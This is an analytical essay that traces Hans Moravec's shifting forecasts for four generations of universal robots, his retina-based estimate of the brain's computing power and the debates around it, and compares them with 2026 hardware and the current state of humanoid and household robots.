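# Hans Moravec's forecast of four generations of universal robots

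## What Moravec forecast, and how his dates changed

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who helped found the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and worked there for the next two decades. In the late 1990s he forecast that general-purpose robots would arrive in four generations, roughly ten years apart, from around 2010 to around 2040. Their minds would be on the scale of a lizard's, a mouse's, a monkey's and finally a human's. In his book *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), he set out the forecast and said he expected machines to surpass people by 2050.

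Moravec reasoned mainly from hardware. He estimated how much computing power it would take to do a brain's work, scaling up from the retina, and then asked when falling prices would make that much computing cheap enough to put in a robot. The forecast could therefore fail if the computing power arrived late, if it arrived without the abilities, or if the abilities appeared in a different order from the one in which animals evolved them. In *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, December 1999), he wrote that if he was wrong to assume the abilities would follow, people would someday find particular animal or human skills that robots still lacked even with enough computing power to match a whole brain. He saw no evidence of such a gap at the time.

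His emphasis on hardware came from experience. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table with a television camera, steered by a large remote computer. By 1980 the Cart could map a few obstacles and drive around them, but it needed five hours to cover 30 meters. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) rated this performance as equal to a slug's. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a company that makes self-guiding vehicles for warehouses and factories.

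### The four generations

Moravec uses "universal robot" to mean a mass-produced mobile robot that people can program for almost any physical chore, much as they can program a computer for almost any information task. He makes this comparison in *Universal Robots* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of the book's fourth chapter. Unlike a factory arm or a robot vacuum cleaner, which does one job, a universal robot would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, given a program for each.

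Moravec measured the robots' computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very small operation, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. The MIPS figures in the table come from the December 1999 article, which gives dates for only the first and last generations. The two dates in between follow from Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), in which he said he allowed ten years for each step.

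| Generation | Animal | MIPS | Date | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | Runs programs for almost any simple chore |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | about 2020 | Learns on the job from reward and penalty |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | about 2030 | Rehearses tasks in a simulation before doing them |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 2040 | Abstracts, generalizes and reasons |

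High-end desktop computers had just reached 1,000 MIPS when Moravec published these numbers, and a $1,600 Apple laptop ran at a little over 500. The first generation of robots would therefore need about five times the computing power of the best desktops, and the fourth about 100,000 times.

### The hopes of the 1970s

By 1999 Moravec had been forecasting dates for human-level machines for a quarter of a century. He described these forecasts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His advisor at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was trying to get a computer to see in stereo at the time, and his machine could not do it at a useful speed. He estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations per second, a million times as many as the computers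 AI researchers were using.

In 1974 Moravec thought the gap could close in about ten years. Intel had begun selling a computer on a single chip, and a project on the scale of the Apollo moon program might wire a million of them together for a few billion dollars.

Moravec (1978) was bolder about cost in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, where he expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the five after that. At that rate, a million dollars, which a single university department might have raised, would buy enough hardware to match a human being by the late 1980s. He wrote of achieving human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

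The big project never came. By his later account, Moravec still thought at the end of the 1970s that a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about twenty years if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting even that effort. His early dates had all depended on somebody deciding to pay, and from then on he asked when computing would become so cheap that nobody needed to make a special effort.

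### What *Mind Children* predicted

Readers still disagree about what Moravec forecast in his first book, *Mind Children* (1988). In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, cited the book as having forecast strong AI for about 2010. If that is right, Moravec's forecast was badly wrong, and he then made his date thirty years later. Several commenters, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, objected and consulted the book's text.

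In the sentence at issue, which is about computers, Moravec assumed that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations per second. If the rate of improvement held, he wrote, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. Christiano read the surrounding pages as placing AI's transformative effects somewhere between those two years, with wide error bars. Another commenter pointed to "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68, which would mean 2028, and took it to refer to intelligent machines. A third, who skimmed the book, thought that this passage was also about computing power. The same reader found something closer to a forecast of robots on page 70. There Moravec described the robot that will "work alongside us in half a century", or by 2038 if counted from 1988, with reasoning far better than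 a person's and about the same ability to perceive and move.

Moravec's 2010 date was for expensive hardware, not for AI. In his 2004 account, he says that an AI supercomputer had come to seem unlikely before he wrote the book, so he plotted when the power would reach an affordable machine. This answers the best argument for reading 2010 as a date for AI, which is that Moravec believed computing power was the bottleneck and so should have expected results soon after a laboratory could buy the supercomputer for $10 million. The hardware prediction did come true early. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

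Moravec's later recollections do not fully match *Mind Children*. In 2004 he remembered the target as a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, but the 1988 text gives $1,000 and 2030. In the 1998 interview he said the book gave 2030 as the date for enough computing power for "practical human-level AI". None of these versions puts human-level AI in 2010. The fairest summary is that the book forecast cheap hardware by about 2030 and humanlike robots some years later.

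### A decade for each stage

Three years after that book, Moravec (1991) set out all four stages in *The Universal Robot* and gave each a decade: a "dumb robot" from about 2000 to 2010, learning from 2010 to 2020, mental imagery from 2020 to 2030, and reasoning from 2030 to 2040. He thought the first universal robots would need a billion operations per second, or 1,000 MIPS, a thousand times what desktop computers and robots then had. He expected them to have roughly a reptile's brainpower and "the personality of a washing machine".

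In 1991 Moravec expected mass-produced universal robots to become possible in about a decade, near the start of the first of these periods. By 1995 he had moved the date to the end of that period. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an article based on an interview with Moravec, gives his forecast as universal robots by 2010 and human-level intelligence by 2040, the same dates he published in 1999.

In November 1998, an interviewer for Robot Books pointed out that Moravec had forecast forty years in *Mind Children* and was still forecasting forty years a decade later. The interviewer asked whether this would be like fusion power, always thirty years off. Moravec replied by separating the computers from the robots. He had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to the top of the range in *Mind Children*, and had cut the price at which a robot's computer would be commercially viable from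 $10,000 to $1,000. Both changes pushed back the date for sufficient computing power, but computers had improved so much faster in the 1990s that the date still moved forward, from 2030 to about 2025.

That left about fifteen years between the hardware and the humanlike robot. Moravec attributed this gap to having become "conservative in my old age", and called his ten-year steps leisurely. He thought they were probably too long for the later generations, because each stage in the evolutionary record had taken about half as long as the one before. He expected the work to take another forty years if it were left to him, but thought "vigorous young developers" might finish in under thirty.

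The reply is a good one about hardware, but it understates how consistent he was about the robots. If the half-century passage in *Mind Children* counts as the forecast, his date for a humanlike robot was 2038 in 1988, the 2030s in 1991, and 2040 in 1999. The date hardly moved in eleven years, and the wait shortened from fifty years to about forty. The complaint fits what came next better.

### How 2010 became 2020

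Moravec's date for the first generation began to slip almost as soon as the book was out. In *Robots*, a talk from October 2000, he showed a slide that put universal robots at 2020. The talk's abstract has them "sometime after 2010", so he may have been undecided. The slides suggest why the date moved by ten years. In the 1999 article, industrial vehicles that see in three dimensions would pay for home vacuum cleaners, which would lead to larger robots with arms and then to universal robots, all perhaps by 2010. The slides allow about five years for each step: industrial vehicles in 2005, a mass-market vacuum cleaner in 2010, a robot with arms and several programs in 2015, and the universal robot in 2020. Less than two years before the talk, he had told an interviewer that mass-market utility robots were about five years away.

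Moravec reused one sentence about the first universal robots in several articles, changing little except the numbers, so his later revisions are easy to follow. The December 1999 version gives a date of 2010 and 5,000 MIPS. The version he published in December 2000 gives the same numbers, although the slides gave 2020 two months earlier. In "Robots, After All", published in *Communications of the ACM*, Moravec (2003) changed the numbers to 2020 and 10,000 MIPS. His date for the first generation was now ten years later than it had been in the book, published less than four years before.

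The dates for the later generations moved with it. The 2003 article places the second, third and fourth generations about 30, 40 and 50 years ahead, or roughly 2033, 2043 and 2053. A caption in the same article has robots reaching human scale before 2050, so the fourth-generation date was imprecise by a few years. Either way, Moravec now expected the humanlike robot to be as far off as he had in 1988.

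*Rise of the Robots*, the 1999 Scientific American article, was revised in 2008 and still forecast universal robots by 2010 and human-level machines by 2040. It is unlikely that Moravec had become more optimistic. Seegrid had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007, and they pulled loads along routes that a person had shown them. Nothing in the article suggests that a machine for almost any simple chore was only two years away. The revision updates the computer speeds and the news about Seegrid, but the old dates were probably left over from 1999. Moravec had said in 1998 that he planned to recalibrate in another ten years, but the 2008 text contains no new schedule, so his dates from 2003 are a better guide to what he thought after the book.

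Moravec raised the computing requirement for the first generation over the same years, from 1,000 MIPS in 1991 to 5,000 in 1999, 10,000 in 2003 and 20,000 in the 2008 revision. By 1998 he was assigning a 1,000 MIPS computer to Dustbot, his design for a home vacuum cleaner. The tenfold rise between 1991 and 2003 equaled several years of progress in computers even at the fast pace of the 1990s, when the computing power available at a given price doubled every year.

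The 2003 article also gives higher computing requirements for the later generations than the 1999 one: 300,000 MIPS for the mouse-level robot, 10 million for the monkey-level robot and 300 million for the human-level robot. It still puts the human brain at almost 100 million MIPS, the retina-based estimate from 1999, so the fourth generation would have about three times the computing power that Moravec attributed to a human brain.

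## How Moravec got from the retina to his dates

Moravec set out the calculation behind his dates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a paper that was essentially a chapter of the book. Nobody could measure a brain's computing power directly, so he chose the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function roboticists had already learned to program.

### From the retina to the brain

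The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does more than register light. Its cells pick out edges and movement, and about a million nerve fibers carry the results to the brain, each fiber reporting on its own small region of the image. Moravec took each region to yield about ten detections a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that an efficient program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work therefore comes to:

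1,000,000 regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by size. In the 1998 paper, he estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. In his December 1999 article, he counted only the retina's image-processing circuitry, which weighs 0.02 gram, and got a ratio of 75,000, which gives 75 million MIPS. He used the rounder figure of 100 million. He also used the retina's 50,000 MIPS per gram to compare robots with animals. A first-generation robot's 5,000 MIPS corresponds to a tenth of a gram of brain, about what a goldfish has.

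This retina-based estimate is for programs that do the same job as the tissue without simulating its cells. It works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed that efficient software could imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He estimated memory separately, allowing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which was the ratio in computers throughout their history.

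The journal published the paper with comments and Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, who later became known for work on simulating brains, objected that the retina is a poor sample because it is flat, repetitive and highly optimized, while the cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network that could hold much more computing power. Sandberg instead based his estimate on nerve impulses, or spikes. He assumed the cortex has about 100 million columns of cells, each connected to about 1 percent of the others, for a total of 100 trillion links. If each link carries 100 spikes a second and each spike takes one instruction to process, the total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

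Sandberg also compared numbers of neurons and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. But by Sandberg's count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That ratio is smaller than Moravec's, so scaling by neurons would lower the estimate.

Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He rejected counting spikes because the result of a computation is what matters, "not the fuss in doing it". He accepted that his figure could be too high or too low. Vision is so important that the retina may have evolved to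 be unusually tightly packed, but it also has to be thin and transparent, which may have limited how tightly it could be packed.

The reply is reasonable, but the estimate still rests on one tissue, the retina. A large error in the estimate matters little to the forecast only because computing was improving so fast. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold underestimate delays the hardware by less than seven years.

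### Chess and evolution

Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 256 specialized chips to examine 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of the retina-based estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency, and he took how evenly Kasparov and Deep Blue were matched as support for the estimate.

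The support is weak because Moravec had no independent measure of how efficiently a brain plays chess. Efficiencies of one tenth and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, and they would have made the same match consistent with brains of 30 million and nearly a billion MIPS, respectively.

In 2003 Moravec added a comparison with evolution. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and evolution took another 200 million years to produce a brain as capable as a guppy's. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, so at the same rate they would match the remaining 350 million years of evolution in about 35. This would put human-level robots at about 2038, but the estimate extrapolates from a single interval and assumes that engineering time is proportional to evolutionary time. Moravec did not rely on it for his own schedule that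 year, which put the humanlike robot about 50 years away.

The comparison better supports the idea that engineers can build human-level intelligence at all. In the 1998 commentary, Moravec argued that evolution had reached human intelligence by small steps, each useful in itself. He said engineers could search in the same way and also cheat by "occasionally peeking at the biological answers".

### The price curve

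Moravec's target price for a robot's computer was $1,000. To estimate when that would buy 100 million MIPS, he plotted how much computing power it had bought over the years, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Computing power at a given price rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. It doubled every two years in the first decades after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

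Many engineers expected the curve to flatten. Moravec recalled that they had given detailed reasons for this in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometers across, and that progress had then sped up. He thought the industry would keep finding solutions as long as there was enough money in it.

His date also left room for a slowdown. The $1,600 laptop in his 1999 article gave about 300 MIPS per $1,000, and reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price would take about 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would have happened around 2017.

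The robot dates followed the hardware trend even less closely. Going from 5,000 MIPS in 2010 to 100 million in 2040 is a 20,000-fold increase, or about 14 doublings in 30 years. That is one doubling every 2.1 years, about half the late-1990s pace of one a year. The slower pace reflects the years Moravec allowed for developing the robots and their software once the hardware existed. He made a similar allowance for the first generation. At a doubling a year, the best desktops of 1999 would pass 5,000 MIPS within three years, but he did not expect the robots until 2010.

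### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

If computing power determines how fast AI advances, decades of rapidly improving computers should have produced better robots than the ones Moravec saw in 1990. He argued that AI researchers had not benefited from the improvement. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of the book's third chapter, Moravec attributed the lack of growth in AI researchers' computing power before 1990 to falling spending on each machine. AI laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Each cut in spending canceled out the gain in power per dollar. By 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in a low-end personal computer, and researchers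 had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to them then began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec's evidence that this power mattered came mostly from computer vision. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, a complex gray patch with 10, and a road with 100. With 1,000 MIPS, it could form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. These levels were approximate. Navlab V, a vehicle that drove itself for more than 95 percent of a trip across the United States in 1995, used only a 25-MIPS laptop.

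In the same commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI's progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer in the field. If it depended on the typical computer, firing most of the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest would make AI advance faster. If it depended on the best one, Moravec needed to show how powerful that computer had been, since Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used large parallel machines before 1990. Moravec replied that those machines had been little help. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

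He answered the question about firing researchers with a small model. It starts with 1,000 researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and have a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. Computing power at a given price doubles every year, so their computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If seven eighths of the researchers are fired and the money is spent on bigger computers for the rest, they reach that level in year 17. With only ten researchers left, they reach it in year 14. Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model, which dated only the hardware, was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each.

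Moravec had more trouble with Hanson's other objection. Hanson argued that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess, speech and handwriting, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they knew computers were too slow for them. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with that. Moravec replied that intuition requires both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on the knowledge, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but maintained that computing was the limit "under current circumstances". He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the experiments and data-gathering, so his forecast depended on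 a market for robots as well as on the price of chips.

### Whether the brain is a guide at all

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that the date of humanlike AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could chart only the first of these. The brain shows how much computing one evolved design uses, but engineers might need much more or much less for theirs. Yudkowsky compared Moravec's method to noticing that a brain uses about 20 watts and predicting that AI will arrive in the year computers can use 20 watts.

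Two researchers defended Moravec in the comments. Carl Shulman replied that the computing used in AI had grown by many factors of ten and the human labor by only a few, so forecasters should give computing the most weight. Christiano asked which other method had done better, and thought forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well. He also reported that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000.

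The chess figures support Shulman's view for 1995-level play. Christiano noted that software looks much more important for 2015-level play, because the old programs cannot reach it on any realistic amount of hardware. The fiftyfold saving also weakens Moravec's argument from Deep Blue, since the computing needed for a given standard of chess depends so much on the program.

Yudkowsky's comparison with watts is unfair to Moravec, who could point to vision programs that did more with each tenfold increase in MIPS. Nobody had a similar record for watts. But Yudkowsky was right that a forecaster cannot use such a record to predict when humanlike machines will arrive without also knowing how fast the software will improve. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared the growth of computing for training AI with several estimates drawn from biology, put human-level AI in the 2050s. In *What Happened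 With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that Cotra was close on spending and computing prices but expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, when they improved by about 200 percent. He identified this error as the main reason her forecast was some twenty years too late.

### What became of the hardware forecast

Chip makers do not rate AI processors in MIPS, so checking Moravec's hardware forecast requires converting units. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* page lists the speed of Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, as 2,070 TFLOPS, or 2,070 trillion floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. Moravec put the brain at 100 trillion instructions per second, so if one operation counted as one instruction, Thor would be about twenty times as powerful as his estimate for the brain.

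That count is much too high. Moravec's typical instruction could add two ten-digit numbers, while Thor reaches its top speed on four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Even a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven decimal places, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Nvidia's figure is also for "sparse" calculations, in which half of certain numbers are zeros and the chip skips them. Nvidia originally announced 800 TFLOPS for the Thor range. According to *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders*, the higher figure requires switching from eight-bit numbers to sparse four-bit ones.

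A rough correction is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each, as the research group Epoch AI does to compare chips. Excluding the operations Thor skips because they involve zeros, its four-bit operations are worth about 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or about 130 million MIPS. That is slightly more than Moravec thought was needed to match a human brain.

A MIPS rating describes how fast a computer runs programs in general, but Thor owes its speed to doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, so even the corrected figure is not a true MIPS rating. Moravec made this distinction when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess and 1,000 for everything else. For some work, though, the correction may lower the figure too much. Moravec derived his figure for the brain from edge detection, which suits a chip like Thor well because it repeats a short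 calculation across an image and does not need ten-digit numbers. By his measure, a robot can now carry a computer roughly as fast as a human brain.

Nvidia's Thor kit costs more than $1,000. JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that Nvidia had just raised its price from $3,499 to $5,499. Across all AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that an average dollar bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second at the end of 2025. By the same conversion, $1,000 bought about 44 million MIPS, a little under half of the 100 million Moravec specified. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, and if that continues, $1,000 will buy the full 100 million around the start of 2028.

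This would fall within the decade Moravec predicted, but the comparison is somewhat generous to him because the price covers only the chip. Many of these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars, so nobody can buy $1,000 worth. Prices are also rising. According to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), the increases apply to systems that ship from early 2027.

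The yearly doubling of the late 1990s did not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics processors (GPUs) in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. The hardware came close to Moravec's schedule anyway, partly because he had allowed for a slowdown and partly because AI moved to GPUs and to less precise arithmetic. He had not counted on specialized chips. When the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested in the 1998 commentary that they could provide human-level hardware sooner, Moravec agreed that graphics hardware showed their value but thought the advantage "may be fleeting".

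Memory has fallen far behind speed. At one megabyte per MIPS, a human-scale machine needs 100 terabytes. Nvidia's T4000, a robot module that costs $2,999 when bought by the thousand, has 64 gigabytes, about 1/1,600 as much. Moravec had expected memory and speed to stay in balance in most computers, because customers would spend each extra dollar on whichever was in shorter supply. He knew video processors were an exception, with many MIPS for each megabyte, and robot computers now resemble them.

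Researchers can now begin Moravec's own test of whether any skill remains beyond robots with brain-scale computing. If one does, they will have to find out what brains have that computers lack. Thor has about 25 times the speed he specified for a monkey-level robot, so if robots still lack a skill he expected from the first three generations, slow processors cannot be the reason. By his rule, the lizard level needs 5 gigabytes of memory, the mouse 100 and the monkey 5,000. A T4000 has plenty for the lizard and somewhat too little for the mouse. At the human level the test has barely begun, because the speed is new, the memory is missing, and Moravec allowed about fifteen years between the hardware and the robot.

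## The first two generations, robots for chores and robots that learn

Moravec's first generation needed 5,000 MIPS, and the newest robot computers are thousands of times faster than that. Building a chore robot now depends on the rest of the machine, and on whether anyone can sell it. Moravec expected a series of commercial products to solve those problems, with sales of each one paying for the development of the next.

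### Six months without a serious mistake

He based this plan on a commercial failure. From the late 1980s, small companies built robots that navigated factories by bar codes, walls and doorways. Many customers wanted them for transport, floor cleaning and security patrols, but most lost interest when they learned that an expert had to program each route and return whenever it changed. Moravec concluded that a robot would sell only if it was reasonably priced, customers could install it themselves, and it ran for at least six months without attention. Customers had rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner, rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs, but after six good months they would forgive a breakdown as they would an employee's sick day.

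Some robots on fixed routes had already run for years without a fault, because engineers could fix their failures one at a time, starting with the most common. Robots that chose their own routes lasted only days in an office hallway. Most used two-dimensional maps, on which different places looked alike and obstacles above or below the scanning height did not appear. Moravec's remedy was a three-dimensional map, which held a thousand times as much information.

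The first product would be a basketball-sized "navigation head" with several pairs of cameras, fitted to existing factory vehicles. A worker would lead the vehicle along its route once. Moravec counted 10,000 automatic carts, 100,000 cleaning machines and perhaps a million forklifts that could use one. The same technology would then go into a vacuum cleaner for about $1,000. His design, Dustbot, would memorize a home in three dimensions and empty and recharge itself at a dock, and Moravec thought it would stay out of trouble "for years at a stretch". Later models would have arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up, and their larger successors would become the universal robot.

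### Vacuums and warehouse vehicles

The home vacuum arrived before the factory vehicles and had almost none of their intelligence. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002 for about $200, a year before Moravec co-founded Seegrid. Moravec (2003) explained in his encyclopedia article *robotics* that it covered a room by combining simple behaviors, such as spiraling over open floor, bouncing along edges, backing away from drops and wriggling free when stuck. He credited it with "a fraction of the wits of a beetle". It had no map. Moravec had overestimated how much intelligence this market required, probably because he had based his standards on factories. A small vacuum that misses a patch of carpet does little harm, and its owner can pick it up and move it.

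The abilities Moravec wanted came later. Neato's XV-11 mapped rooms with a laser in 2010, the year he had predicted for a mass-market vacuum in his slides from 2000, and iRobot sold its first self-emptying model in 2018. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once directed MIT's AI laboratory, put the company's total at 55 million cleaning robots in homes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 review of his own forecasts. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024, 97 percent of them for domestic tasks (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, 2025).

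Factory vehicles also did well, though Seegrid's first sales came a little later than the slides had forecast. Wiley Industry News' *Global boom in service robots* (2025) reports the IFR's figure of 102,900 transport robots sold in 2024, up 14 percent in a year. In 1999 Moravec had counted only 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide. The real sales totals are higher than the IFR's because, according to its *Service robots see global growth boom* (2025), the federation surveyed 294 suppliers and did not scale up the results. Some of these vehicles need very little supervision. Brooks's current company, Robust AI, has robots in warehouses and factories across North America with no remote operators, and workers can redirect a robot by taking hold of it and steering.

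The next step in Moravec's forecast was a home robot with an arm, which his slides dated to 2015. Roborock started selling a vacuum with a folding arm in 2025, but the arm lifts only about 300 grams, enough for a sock. iRobot, which had opened the market, went bankrupt that December without having sold a home robot with an arm. Robot vacuums sold in the tens of millions, as Moravec had hoped, but the profits did not pay for a chore robot. Investors are funding its development instead, and most of their money has gone to companies that skipped the intermediate machines and started with humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape.

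### The person-sized robot in late 2026

Factories now mass-produce humanoids, but estimates of how many vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one estimate of 19,100 worldwide, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's figure of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments at more than 40,000. Even the lowest figure would satisfy the "mass-produced" part of Moravec's definition.

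Prices vary just as widely. AgiBot, the largest maker, said it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the half-year and earned nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million), or at most about $31,000 per robot, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The American company Agility Robotics has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, about ten times as much per robot.

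Few humanoid robots do chores. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Agility, which has the longest commercial record of any humanoid company, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of $2.5 billion. In the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and took in $174,362. Its flagship customer was using three of its machines, and its $300 million order comes from a related party and ships in 2027.

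The best evidence of useful work comes from factories. Figure, a California company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over eleven months. The robots ran for about 1,250 hours (52 days). This was production work, but the robots repeated a single task at a fixed station. Robots that stay in one place have run for far longer. An arm called Sawyer, from another of Brooks's companies, had run for 35,236 hours (four years) when a factory in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. As in the 1990s, engineers can make a robot reliable when they can arrange its work in advance.

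Homes are much harder to arrange, and the most prominent home humanoid still relies on human operators. NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that he expected it in American homes by the end of the year, with operators steering it at first. Hale (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* that it was shipping by late October. The same month, the Russian magazine Computerra (2026) reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot.

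Promotional videos are a poor guide to what the robots can do on their own. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six makers in October. Only three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One had a partial label, five had none, and the reviewers could not check the last one.

### Brooks against the developers

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He listed twelve reasons not to believe what the heads of humanoid companies promise, including that the robots grasp painfully slowly, usually with a simple pinch, and that nobody has shown one feeling for an object it cannot see or handling several small things in one hand. He added that they are unsafe to stand near when they walk and that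 their batteries last minutes.

Some of the list is too harsh. Brooks wrote that the robots had demonstrated no practical work, which Figure's months at BMW contradict. He also wrote that they could not recharge themselves, but the Chinese company UBTECH had already shown one swapping its own battery. He also has a commercial interest, since Robust AI sells wheeled robots. His claim that every company's plan for homes involved a remote operator has held up better, as NEO still had one ten months later.

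The developers expect to remove the operators quickly. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, calling useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Six months later, Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Neither man is a neutral judge. Huang, for example, sells the computers that go into these robots.

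Moravec wrote in 1999 that robot arms adequate for manual work already existed and that only the artificial brain was missing. Erik Nieves, who runs Plus One Robotics, took the opposite view about hands in Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (2026). He said a dexterous hand would need a tiny motor in every knuckle, and "those motors don't exist today". 1X has tried to avoid the need for such motors by moving the fingers with tendons, much as muscles in the human forearm do. In *Neo robot hands breakthrough can build LEGOs, unzip jackets*, Ulanoff (2026) described the new hands building with LEGO, unzipping a jacket and opening a bag of snacks. The hands can also sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) cautioned in *Home robots can already walk* that everyday chores would still require reliable autonomy.

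Remote operation offers a rough test of Moravec's view that the brain is the main obstacle, because the operator supplies a human brain. If a robot can do a chore under remote control, its body is good enough and only the software is missing. If it can't, the fault is probably in the hands or the sensors. 1X's operators can presumably do at least some housework through its robot, since the company would otherwise have little to sell. Moravec was probably right about the simple chores he had in mind, but Brooks and Nieves have the stronger case on finer work.

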